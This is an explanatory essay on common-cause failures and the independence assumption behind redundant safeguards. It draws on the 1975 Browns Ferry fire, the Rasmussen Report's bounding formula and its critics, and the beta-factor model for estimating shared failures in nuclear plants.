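# Common-cause failures and the independence assumption behind layered safeguards

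## Independent safeguards and the Browns Ferry fire of 1975

Engineers protect dangerous machinery with several safeguards because no single one is reliable enough to guard against the worst accidents. A safeguard, or layer, is any device, barrier, check or procedure meant to stop an accident if others fail, such as a relief valve, a standby pump, a concrete building around a reactor, or an operator with a checklist. The case for using several rests on multiplying their probabilities of failure, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another, and often they do not.

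Suppose three safeguards each have a failure probability per demand of 1/100, meaning that each fails on average once in every hundred times it is needed. If the failures are independent, so that knowing one safeguard has failed does not change the probability that the others fail, the chance that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. This makes layering attractive, because a few hundred trials give a fair idea of whether a device fails once in a hundred demands, but hardly anyone can test a device often enough to show that it fails only once in a million.

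That multiplication is a special case. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where P(B given A) is the conditional probability that safeguard B fails on those occasions when A has failed. Under independence it equals plain P(B). A third safeguard adds a factor P(C given A and B). If whatever defeats A always defeats the other two, both conditional probabilities are 1 and the answer is 1/100 × 1 × 1. That is one in a hundred, ten thousand times the earlier figure, and the extra safeguards have bought nothing. Milder dependence also does plenty of damage. Put P(B given A) at one in ten and P(C given A and B) at one in two, and all three fail in five demands out of ten thousand, 500 times as often as the simple product suggests. In every one of these cases a test of any single safeguard would show the same one failure in a hundred, so testing them one at a time cannot tell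 the cases apart.

A shared cause can matter even if it is rare. If an event that disables all three safeguards occurs once in ten thousand demands, it alone makes total failure about a hundred times more likely than one in a million. Making the individual units more reliable would barely change that total.

### Redundancy, diversity and shared causes

Defence in depth means protecting against an accident with several successive safeguards, so that no single failure can cause it. Redundancy means having more units than a job needs, often identical ones, such as two pumps where one would do. Diversity means doing one job by different means, such as an electric pump and a steam-driven one, so that one weakness is less likely to affect both. A common-cause failure, often called a common-mode failure in the 1970s, is the failure of two or more units from a shared cause. In *WASH-1400 The Reactor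 Safety Study*, a short history of reactor risk assessment, Bartel (2016) gives the example of two pumps that fail because of the same incorrect maintenance.

In a cascade, unlike a common-cause failure, one failure causes the next. For example, one pump stops, and its partner burns out from carrying double the load. Both patterns raise P(B given A), so the same arithmetic applies, but they need different remedies. An engineer can guard against a cascade by weakening the link between the units, for instance by making each pump strong enough to carry the whole load. That does not help against a common cause, which affects each unit directly, so the engineer has to keep it from reaching both.

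The usual shared causes of failure are location, power supply, design, maintenance, calibration and environment. A flood can disable two pumps in the same room, and two pumps on one electrical board lose power if the board fails. Identical units have the same design faults. A crew that misreads a manual repeats the mistake on every unit it services, and a technician who sets three alarms using one faulty gauge sets all three wrong. Heat, vibration and earthquakes can affect all the equipment in an area. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum 2015) describes how an earthquake cut off outside power to Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011 and tsunami water then flooded the site's emergency supplies, after which three reactor cores overheated. Diversity, the use of different types of equipment, protects against only some of these causes. For example, a steam-driven pump does not share an electric pump's motor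 faults, but the same fire can destroy both.

### Estimates before 1975

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, faced this problem well before Browns Ferry. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory studied the possible consequences of a severe reactor accident for the AEC. The study, WASH-740, assumed that the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC had only a poll of experts to indicate how likely such an accident was, and they put it at around one in a million per reactor-year. Bartel notes that some of the experts it approached refused to give any number, for fear of lending credence to the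 idea that one could exist.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lead to better results. But reactors had grown and the estimated consequences were worse, so the AEC looked for probabilities to present with them. Bartel reports that a contractor in California put the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. According to Wellock, the historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, the contractor had limited operating records and could say only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in every 500 years of operation. He attributes the range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ to a second, "quasi-quantitative" estimate that combined judgement, failure data and block diagrams of the plant. If Wellock is right, the AEC had two estimates, and the upper limit of the first was 200,000 times the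 highest figure in the second.

The AEC trusted neither, and it trusted the very small numbers least. A reactor with an accident rate of 10⁻¹⁶ a year would run, on average, for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. Even at the pessimistic end of the range, a reactor that had been running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one. The range spanned eight orders of magnitude, and Bartel writes that the AEC understood that much of the error came from uncertainty about common-cause accidents. For example, if eight independent safeguards each fail once in a hundred demands, the probability that all eight fail together is 10⁻¹⁶. But if the calculation overlooks a single event that has a probability of one in a million and defeats all eight, that answer is too low by a factor of ten billion. The AEC did not publish the update.

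The same gap appeared a few years later in a narrower dispute over emergency shutdown systems. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated that a reactor's shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand demands. His estimate included shared causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect common to all the relays. A defect of that sort had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. General Electric, which supplied the Browns Ferry reactors, put the odds of such a failure during a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figure "nonsense". According to Wellock, other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a range that includes Epler's estimate. They could not verify their figures exactly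 either, but could at least compare them with experience.

In 1966 reviewers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through its containment building. Some of the AEC's advisers wanted diverse, independent safety systems and a stronger building. General Electric proposed instead to make the emergency core cooling system, the pumps and pipes that supply water to the core when the normal supply fails, so redundant that a meltdown would not be credible. Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff objected that the proposal overlooked the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". The AEC refused to give up containment in exchange for better cooling, but one of its task forces endorsed the redundant cooling system. The 1967 design criteria loosened the requirements for the building somewhat, so safety now depended a good deal on emergency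 cooling.

### The fire of 22 March 1975

The Browns Ferry plant in Alabama belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power agency. At noon that day Units 1 and 2, which shared a control room, were running at full power, and a third reactor was under construction. The cable spreading room was directly below the control room. There, cables from the control panels fanned out into trays and passed through the walls towards the reactor buildings.

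Workers had opened the seal around one such passage to add cables for a design change, and were closing it again. Ventilation kept the pressure in the cable room slightly above that in the Unit 1 reactor building, so air flowed through any gap. The workers looked for gaps by holding up a candle and watching the flame, according to *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to other plants twelve days after the fire. The NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator that January. *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), a critic's account that quotes the workers' statements at length, reports that an inspector then stuffed polyurethane foam into a hole two inches by four and checked it with the candle again. The draught sucked the flame in, and the foam caught fire at about 12:20.

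The men beat at the fire with a flashlight, stuffed rags into the hole and emptied extinguishers into it. The draught carried the extinguishing agents and the flames through the hole, and the men apparently did not realise that the fire was spreading along the cables on the far side of the wall. About 15 minutes passed before anyone sounded an alarm. The plant's emergency procedure listed two different telephone numbers for reporting a fire.

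At 12:40 the Unit 1 operator saw all the emergency core cooling pumps start for no apparent reason. Panel lights brightened, dimmed and went out. He switched off equipment he did not need, and it started again. At 12:51 he shut the reactor down. Shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps giving off heat from radioactive decay. Unless somebody replaces the water that boils away, the core is eventually exposed and melts.

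Three minutes later, according to the clock times in the NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry*, Unit 1 lost the electrical boards that supplied its cooling systems. At about one o'clock the valves on the main steam lines closed, as they are designed to do when their controls fail. Steam could no longer reach the condenser, and the main feedwater pumps, which ran on that steam, stopped, in a small cascade within the common-cause failure. The fire had also disabled the high-pressure emergency systems. That left the pump that served the control rod drives, which the operator turned up to maximum.

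It was not enough, and by about 1:30 he knew that he could not hold the water level. The operators used the four relief valves they still controlled to let out steam and lower the pressure from 1,020 pounds per square inch to below 350. At that pressure, a condensate booster pump, which was part of the plant's ordinary equipment rather than its emergency cooling, could force water into the reactor. As the pressure fell, the water dropped from its normal level of 5.08 metres above the fuel to 1.22 metres, before the booster pump raised it again. Unit 2 also lost much of its emergency equipment, but it kept enough high-pressure water throughout.

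Through the afternoon, crews tried to reach valves in the reactor building that would have restored normal heat removal, but dense smoke forced them back, and their air tanks lasted 18 minutes. The control room's outgoing telephone line, which operators were using to direct men at hand-operated valves, failed at 1:57. Electricians had disabled the built-in carbon dioxide system in the cable room, and metal plates left over from construction blocked its manual controls. The fire chief of the nearby town of Athens kept recommending water, but the plant superintendent did not agree to use it until the early evening. Water then put the fire out quickly.

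The situation was worst at about 6 p.m., more than five and a half hours after the candle started the fire, when the relief valves lost the compressed air that operated them and closed. Pressure in Unit 1 rose until the booster pump could no longer push water in, and the reactor again depended on the control rod drive system for water. Comey thought this supply would probably not have prevented a meltdown a few hours later. A more reassuring analysis in the NRC record lists alternatives that nobody used: a spare drive pump, Unit 2's drive pump, the standby pumps of another system, and a cooling system that needed only a short piece of pipe stored nearby. But according to Comey, the spare pump was out of order and the operators did not know they could use Unit 2's. A backup that operators do not know about deserves little credit in a reliability calculation. The relief valves worked again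 at 9:50 p.m., the booster pump resumed, and normal shutdown cooling began the next morning. The fuel was undamaged.

The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, according to *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions* (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that 628 of these served safety equipment, and that they came from both Division I and Division II, the plant's supposedly separate sets. Unit 1 lost its entire emergency core cooling system. "That sorta shoots your redundancy," an NRC official told a TVA manager on the telephone that evening, after the manager remarked that everything for the two units came through that one room.

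### The rules before and after

Rules against this kind of failure existed before the fire. From 1967 the AEC's draft design criteria applied a single-failure test to electric power and core cooling, among other systems. Its first fire regulation, of February 1971, required owners to design and locate important equipment to minimise the probability and effect of fires, and to use noncombustible materials "wherever practical". A guide on the physical independence of electric systems followed in February 1974, after Unit 1 had received its operating licence.

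Browns Ferry did not meet even the requirements then in force. Lochbaum writes that a year and a day before the fire, AEC inspectors and managers recorded that cable installations at the plant "did not meet the intent" of its safety analysis report, the document that describes a plant's design to the regulator. Nobody corrected them. The foam in the seal was highly combustible and lacked the fire-retardant coating that the design required. Two days before the fire, a similar one had started, but it was controlled and went out. Shift engineers agreed after that earlier fire that the candle checks should stop, but management did not act.

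The official response took almost six years. An NRC review group found "serious design inadequacies in fire protection", in the words of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Special Projects*, and made more than fifty recommendations in February 1976. Guidelines came that May. In November 1980 the NRC published binding rules, known as Appendix R, which took effect in February 1981 for plants already operating before 1979. They required that one full set of the cables and equipment needed for safe shutdown stay free of fire damage, and gave owners three main ways to ensure it where redundant sets ran close together:

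- a fire barrier between the sets, rated to last three hours;
- at least 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- a one-hour barrier around one of the sets, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

These measures lower P(B given A) for one shared cause, fire. They do not address a design fault or a bad calibration, and they depend on the barriers working. Many of the fire-resistant wraps that plant owners had bought failed early in tests in the late 1980s and early 1990s. One that was rated for an hour failed in under ten minutes. In 2004 the NRC added an alternative set of rules based on fire modelling and risk assessment. By Lochbaum's count, about a third of US reactors, including all three at Browns Ferry, complied with neither the original rules nor the alternative at the end of 2015.

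Lochbaum has given grounds for thinking that the plant failed to practise layering at Browns Ferry, and for thinking that layering itself failed. His 2015 article dwells on the inspectors' ignored complaint. Seven months later, in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, Lochbaum (2016) found in the fire a shortcoming of defence in depth itself, that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers". The breaches explain a great deal, especially how the fire started and why it had so much to burn, but not everything. Comey pointed out that every US nuclear plant had a cable spreading room under its control room, and that the regulators had let them all run. The 1971 regulation specified no distance between redundant cables. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, the NRC's own reviewers, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), observed that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been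 evident when the AEC licensed the plant. Some of the regulator's advice had even made matters worse. Wellock wrote in a 2013 post for the NRC that the regulator had favoured carbon dioxide over water in electrical areas, against the recommendation of fire insurers.

The NRC wrote new rules for the whole industry, specifying separation distances and hours of fire resistance, instead of just enforcing the old ones. This suggests that following the old rules would not have been enough, and that everyone had been counting safeguards incorrectly. The drawings showed Division I and Division II as two safeguards, but a fire in the trays where their cables ran together could disable both. For such a fire, a probability calculation that multiplied their separate failure rates would have been wrong however carefully TVA had maintained each division. Having several layers is still a sound idea, but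 they shouldn't be treated as independent just because they have different names.

The last safeguard to hold was the workers' improvisation, which no designer had counted. The operators cooled Unit 1 with a booster pump meant for generating electricity, and other workers hauled spools of cable across open ground from the plant's water intake to restore power to vital equipment. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, used Browns Ferry as their example of human adaptability, which risk calculations leave out and so tend to make the risk too high. They were reviewing the Rasmussen Report of October 1975, a government study that also tried to calculate how likely the fire had been to melt the core. They thought its treatment of common-cause failures might make the calculated risk too low, and they could not say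 which error was larger. Improvisation is also hard to count as a safeguard in advance. It worked at Browns Ferry partly because the fire happened to leave the booster pump running and four relief valves under the operators' control, and the operators lost control of those valves too for almost four hours that evening.

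## The Rasmussen Report's estimate of shared failures and its critics

The Rasmussen Report, formally the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), used the failure rates of individual parts to estimate how often a nuclear plant's core would melt. The AEC, which had shelved its own estimates in the 1960s, commissioned the study, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. The study took three years and cost millions of dollars, and the printed report is nearly a foot thick.

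No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the team could not estimate the frequency of core melts from past cases. It examined in detail one boiling-water reactor, the type used at Browns Ferry, and one pressurised-water reactor, the other main American type. It then applied the results to about a hundred plants. The final estimate, restated in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), was 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, or one in 20,000 years of running a single reactor. The team allowed for an error of a factor of five.

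### Finding shared causes with fault trees

The calculation used event trees and fault trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard that should respond, depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. If either of two faults is enough to cause a failure, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. If the failure requires both faults, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, which assumes the faults are independent.

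A fault tree that is detailed enough reveals many shared causes. In the pressurised-water plant, one storage tank supplied both halves of the system that sprays water inside the containment building, as well as the low-pressure emergency cooling. A ruptured tank or a plugged vent therefore appeared in the tree for each of them, and the team could count it as a single failure that disabled them all. The team also looked for shared human errors. The boiling-water plant had four redundant service water pumps that an operator had to start, and the team reasoned that an operator who failed to start one would probably not start the others.

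Other shared causes, such as a manufacturing defect, a maintenance crew's bad habit, or the heat and steam after an accident, were harder to diagram. For these, the team used a bounding formula, which it explained in an appendix issued with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975).

### The geometric midpoint

Safeguards cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the team took the smallest individual failure probability as its upper bound on the probability of joint failure. Its lower bound was the product of the individual probabilities, which is the probability of joint failure if the failures are independent. Its best estimate was the geometric mean of the two bounds, the square root of their product, which lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.

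In the team's own example, a system has two sets of amplifiers and fails if both are miscalibrated in the unsafe direction. Each set has a 10⁻³ probability of being miscalibrated that way.

- Upper bound: 10⁻³, if an error on the first set always means an error on the second.
- Lower bound: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, if the errors are independent.
- Midpoint: √(10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The team chose the midpoint because it saw neither strong dependence nor strong independence. This means that when the first set is wrong, the second is also wrong about 3% of the time. That figure comes from the formula, not from calibration records. For two units that each fail with probability p, the midpoint is p^1.5, so the probability that the second fails given that the first has failed is √p. Units that fail once in a hundred demands get a conditional probability of one in ten, and units that fail once in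 ten thousand get one in a hundred. The formula therefore makes dependence weaker as the units become more reliable. There is no engineering reason to expect this, and the opposite is quite possible, because good manufacture and testing may remove the independent faults and leave the shared ones.

The team did not simply insert the midpoint and move on. It gave the joint probability a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, with the median at the midpoint and 90% of the distribution within the bounds. A computer then drew values at random from this and the study's other distributions, so the uncertainty carried through to the system results. But the study usually reported medians, and a very wide log-normal distribution has a mean far above its median. The mean is what determines how many accidents to expect across many plants. If 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³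 are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is

σ = ln(10⁻³ / 3.16 × 10⁻⁵) / 1.645 ≈ 2.1.

The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which is about nine here. The mean is therefore roughly 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly a third of the upper bound. For an ordinary component whose failure rate is known to within a factor of three, the mean would be only about 25% higher than the median.

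The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appendix explains that even the upper bound is valid only if the single unit's failure probability already includes the shared cause, or if the shared cause is too rare to change that probability noticeably. For example, a pump's record in normal service gives no upper bound on how often two pumps will fail in a fire.

### Why the team thought shared failures changed little

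The team found that the formula hardly mattered for many of its systems, because they already contained a single part whose failure would disable them, and such failures dominated the estimate. At worst, a shared cause makes a double failure as likely as a single one. In the study's data, the least reliable active components, such as pumps and valves, were unavailable about once in a thousand demands, and the least reliable passive ones, such as pipes, about once in ten thousand. Adding an equally likely shared failure would about double the estimated chance of system failure, and the team needed an answer only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The team found exceptions, mostly involving human error, harsh environments and external events.

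A similar argument applied to whole accidents. The event trees for the pressurised-water reactor contained about 130,000 possible sequences. Engineering logic reduced these to about 650. For example, the pumps cannot start without electricity, so there was no need to consider whether they would start after a power failure. Dropping sequences that were much less likely than others with a similar release of radioactivity left 78. Of these, 51 involved the failure of only one system or element, so there was no second system to fail from the same cause. The other 27 could be reduced to six pairs of systems.

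The arithmetic is sound for the accidents on the list. When one likely failure dominates the risk, a flaw shared by two reliable components adds little to it. The team also checked what it discarded by treating double and triple failures as single ones to see whether they could matter. But none of this helps with an initiating event that nobody has analysed. The draft of August 1974 contained no numerical estimate for a large electrical fire. The team added one after Browns Ferry and reported that it did not significantly change the results.

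### The Lewis group's objections

In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, whose seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In their September 1978 report, Lewis and colleagues called the midpoint formula the "square-root bounding model" and said the criticism of it was entirely justified.

Their main example was the failure of three adjacent control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. A single rod failed with a probability of 10⁻⁴, so if failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, the study assumed that all three failed in one of every hundred cases where one did, which gives 10⁻⁶. The geometric midpoint of the two bounds is 10⁻⁹, while their plain average is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The group wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

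The group considered the lower bound absurdly low, and the formula is very sensitive to it. If the analysts had made it a hundred times lower, the midpoint would have been ten times lower, although nothing about the rods had changed. Using the mean of the log-normal distribution does not solve the problem. With 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ as the 5th and 95th percentiles, the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the supposed maximum.

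Operating experience allowed a partial check of the study's estimate. During a test at a US-designed boiling-water reactor in Germany, operators had found that the scram system, which inserts the control rods in an emergency, was inoperable. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years, or 1.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system would be unavailable when needed was about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four to five times the study's estimate. One event is weak evidence, but it suggests that the estimate for the whole system was much less wrong than the control-rod example might suggest.

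The square-root method also affected the study's conclusion that earthquakes contributed little to the risk. The team had reasoned that at least two safety systems would have to fail, and had used the method to estimate how often they would, even though an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once. It had also neglected to allow for the number of possible pairs of systems. The group considered the question unresolved, citing calculations by Hsieh and Okrent of the University of California, Los Angeles, which suggested that earthquakes might contribute significantly.

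Lewis and colleagues were certain that the error bands on the core-melt estimate were too narrow, whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. They thought a factor of five was not enough, given the sparse data, the arbitrary models and the extension of the results from two plants to a hundred. For instance, the boiling-water plant studied in the Rasmussen Report had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after one type of accident by a factor of ten, but many reactors in 1975 lacked this feature. Where data were lacking, the group preferred to give only bounds, provided these were narrow enough to be useful.

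The group also doubted that the list of accidents was complete. Defenders had argued that a shared cause can melt a core only through some sequence on an event tree, so no new sequences were needed. The group replied that the study had kept only sequences that looked reasonably likely under normal analysis, and that a shared cause could make a discarded one likely. It recommended working from the causes instead, most of which were known and could be listed: fire, earthquakes, violence, explosions, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and storms. If a plant had adequate defences against each, much of the argument over formulas would no longer matter.

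### The one-in-300 calculation

The study put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would melt the core at one in 300. By 1978, the industry had about 300 reactor-years of experience with its largest reactors and had had one such fire. Multiplying that fire rate by the one in 300 chance of a melt gives about 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, a fifth of the study's whole estimate. If the true chance of a melt had been one in 30, fires alone would have contributed twice as much as everything the study had counted.

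Lewis and colleagues objected to how the team arrived at the figure. Seven of Unit 1's eleven relief valves failed early in the fire, and the last four failed about five and a half hours in. Losing those four sooner would have been more dangerous, because the reactor was boiling off water faster earlier in the fire. To estimate the chance of an earlier failure, the team assumed that the valves failed at random, at a constant rate, with an average life equal to the five and a half hours observed, which makes the probability of failure before that point 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%.

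The valves failed because they ran on compressed air from a shared supply, which the operators had used up by working the valves repeatedly to keep the pressure down. The team modelled this common-cause failure as random, even though its mechanism was known. The group compared the calculation to watching a car travel 250 miles on a tank of petrol and concluding that it has roughly a one-in-seven chance of travelling 500 miles on the next tank.

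It is unclear which way this biased the result. A high chance of losing the valves early makes a core melt look more likely, but the team used the same kind of random model for repair times, which allows for almost instant repairs and so makes a melt look less likely. The group declined to say whether one in 300 was better or worse than other people's figures. It found few truly random elements in the events of that day, and thought that arguments about whether the fire had been a "near miss" had distracted people from the fire's lessons.

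### Other critics and the replies

Joel Yellin of MIT had criticised the study's handling of dependent failures in a 1976 review in the Bell Journal of Economics, two years before the Lewis group. In 1977 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, published a longer critique. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* argued that fault trees could help engineers compare designs but could not supply trustworthy absolute probabilities. It also argued that the study gave too little weight to design errors and poor quality control, both typical shared causes of failure. The Lewis group's discussion of Browns Ferry lends some support to this second point, because the cabling breaches there led the group to ask how confident anyone could be that a reactor matched its drawings.

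The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reprinted a letter from the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit agency, which quoted an estimate that reliability predictions in other industries were generally too optimistic by a factor of two to six, and sometimes by much more. The radar on the F-111D military aircraft was supposed to run for 193 hours between failures but ran for less than one. A NASA official described a system on which six redundant components had all failed. The study team answered with 50 cases in which fault trees had predicted failure rates to within a factor of four. Lewis and colleagues noted that these were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depended on a single component. Accurate predictions for such devices are little evidence that fault trees work for redundant systems, whose components may not fail independently.

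The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, was more reassuring, concluding that the study's results were at most a factor of four too optimistic. That would raise the core-melt estimate to as much as 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, or one in 5,000, still within the study's own error band.

Despite their objections, Lewis and colleagues called the general method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, especially to rank risks. The Rasmussen Report had traced the largest contribution to core melt in the pressurised-water plant to a problem with a check valve, and owners of the reactors concerned had already dealt with it. A ranking like this can be useful even if the absolute numbers are wrong. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than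 experience alone could establish.

### Three Mile Island and the precursor study

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had compared early deaths from reactor accidents favourably with deaths from car crashes, hurricanes and other hazards. It also stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

Two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. The study had identified operating disturbances, small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The accident therefore improved the reputation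 of the study's method, even though it cast doubt on its numerical estimate of the risk. Official investigators recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, and the NRC and plant owners began new studies.

The accident also allows a rough test of the estimate. By the end of 1979, US commercial reactors had run for about 430 reactor-years. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2%, or about 10% at the top of the study's error band. One accident is not conclusive, but it is stronger evidence against the central estimate than against the upper end.

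Minarick and Kukielka made fuller use of operating experience in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the NRC. They screened about 19,400 reports that plant owners had sent to the regulator between 1969 and 1979, and picked out 169 events that could have been steps towards a severe accident. They used event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed in each event, then added up these chances and divided by the years of operation. If two pumps had failed together, the calculation included the joint failure as it had happened, whatever the cause, so nobody had to guess how often such failures might occur. This reduced the method's reliance on the independence assumption but did not remove it, because the analysts still had to estimate how the remaining safeguards would have behaved.

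They estimated between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, or roughly one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. This is 34 to 90 times the Rasmussen figure for core melt, although severe core damage is a somewhat broader category. A few events, including Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, accounted for most of the estimate.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, set up by the industry after Three Mile Island, replied that the estimate was about 30 times too high. It argued that the analysts had given too little credit to operators' ability to recover and to other equipment at the plants. Dividing the Oak Ridge range by 30 gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, one to three times the Rasmussen estimate. But Three Mile Island was one severe accident in about 430 reactor-years, a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻³, which is within the original Oak Ridge range. If the industry's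 figure was the average for the 1970s, Three Mile Island was quite an unlucky event. The figure is easier to accept as a forecast for plants modified since the accident.

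## The beta-factor model and its successors

In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at the reactor company General Atomic, proposed estimating shared failures from experience, whereas the Rasmussen team had placed its estimates halfway between two extreme assumptions. Fleming assumed that a fixed fraction of each unit's failures, called the beta factor (β), comes from causes that disable all the redundant units together. Engineers can in principle calculate β from maintenance records. Nuclear analysts have since refined the model a good deal, but they still rely on ratios of this kind.

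Let Q be the probability that one unit fails on demand. The model splits Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. A group of n identical units fails if every unit fails for its own reasons, which has probability ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ, or if the shared cause occurs, which has probability βQ. Adding the two gives

P = ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ + βQ.

The sum double-counts the rare cases in which both units fail independently and a shared failure also occurs, but this makes no practical difference when Q is small. If each unit fails once in a hundred demands and a tenth of its failures are shared, two units fail together with probability 0.009² + 0.001, or about 1.08 × 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁴ if all failures are assumed to be independent.

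| Identical units | Probability that all fail, β = 0 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.08 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |

With β at 0.1, adding a second unit makes total failure about nine times less likely. A third cuts the remaining probability by 7%, and a fourth by less than 0.1%. The probability never falls below βQ however many units are added, so redundancy can improve on a single unit by a factor of at most 1/β, here ten. Halving β, by contrast, would cut the pair's failure probability by 45%. In a pair, shared failures are more common than coincidental independent failures whenever β is larger than about Q, which is nearly always the case with reliable equipment.

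The formula can mislead if an engineer improves the units but leaves β unchanged. Suppose a manufacturer eliminates half of the independent failures in this example and none of the shared ones. Q falls from 0.01 to 0.0055, but shared failures still occur once in a thousand demands, so β rises from 0.1 to 0.18. An analyst who kept the old β would estimate the rate of shared failures at little more than half its true value.

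### Estimating β from failure records

There can be very little evidence of common-cause failures, as with the emergency diesel generators that supply a nuclear plant's pumps when the grid fails. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, used US records containing about 145 independent failures to start and one event in which both generators of a pair failed. The recorded cause of that event was an inadequate procedure. The event accounts for two of the 147 individual failures, so a simple count gives a β of 2/147, or 0.014.

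That count is correct if plants test both generators together. But they usually test them on different dates, and when one fails they have to check the other within 24 hours. A shared fault then has two chances to show up in each round of tests instead of one. The single event implies half the probability per demand, and β is about 1/146, or 0.007.

Since one event is a weak basis for an estimate, analysts combine it with a prior, a starting estimate drawn from many kinds of equipment. The prior that Degonish used is equivalent to about 23 earlier failures, 0.47 of them shared, a ratio of 0.02. Adding the generators' own record gives (0.47 + 1) / (23 + 146), or about 0.0087. Without the one shared event, the estimate would be 0.0028, about a third as large.

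Degonish took 2.2 × 10⁻³ as a representative probability that one generator fails to start. At a β of 0.0087, the probability that a shared cause stops both generators is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ obtained by treating their failures as independent and multiplying the probabilities. Degonish found that β for the generators could range from 0.006 to 0.015, depending on which test schedule an analyst assumes produced the failures and which one the formula is written for. For most other equipment, the records do not show how plants scheduled the tests.

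Kinds of equipment differ widely, and a generic value does not show this. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares priors for separate component types with the general prior. The work comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which keeps the national failure database for the NRC. The shared ratios for pumps and generators were 40 to 70% below the general prior, those for valves were 20 to 100% above it, and those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, were two to three times higher. Strainers plausibly have the highest ratios because the same debris can reach all of them at once.

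One plant may keep its pumps in separate rooms under separate crews, while another has identical pumps side by side. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, list the assumption that the ratio transfers between systems as one of the main limitations of all such models. An analyst who borrows a β assumes that components in the new plant share maintenance, layout and procedures to about the same extent as those in the plants in the records.

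### Causes that disable only some of the units

In Fleming's model, a cause disables either one unit or all of them. Many real causes disable more than one unit but not all, as when a technician misaligns two valves out of four and then notices the mistake. The simplification therefore matters only for groups larger than two.

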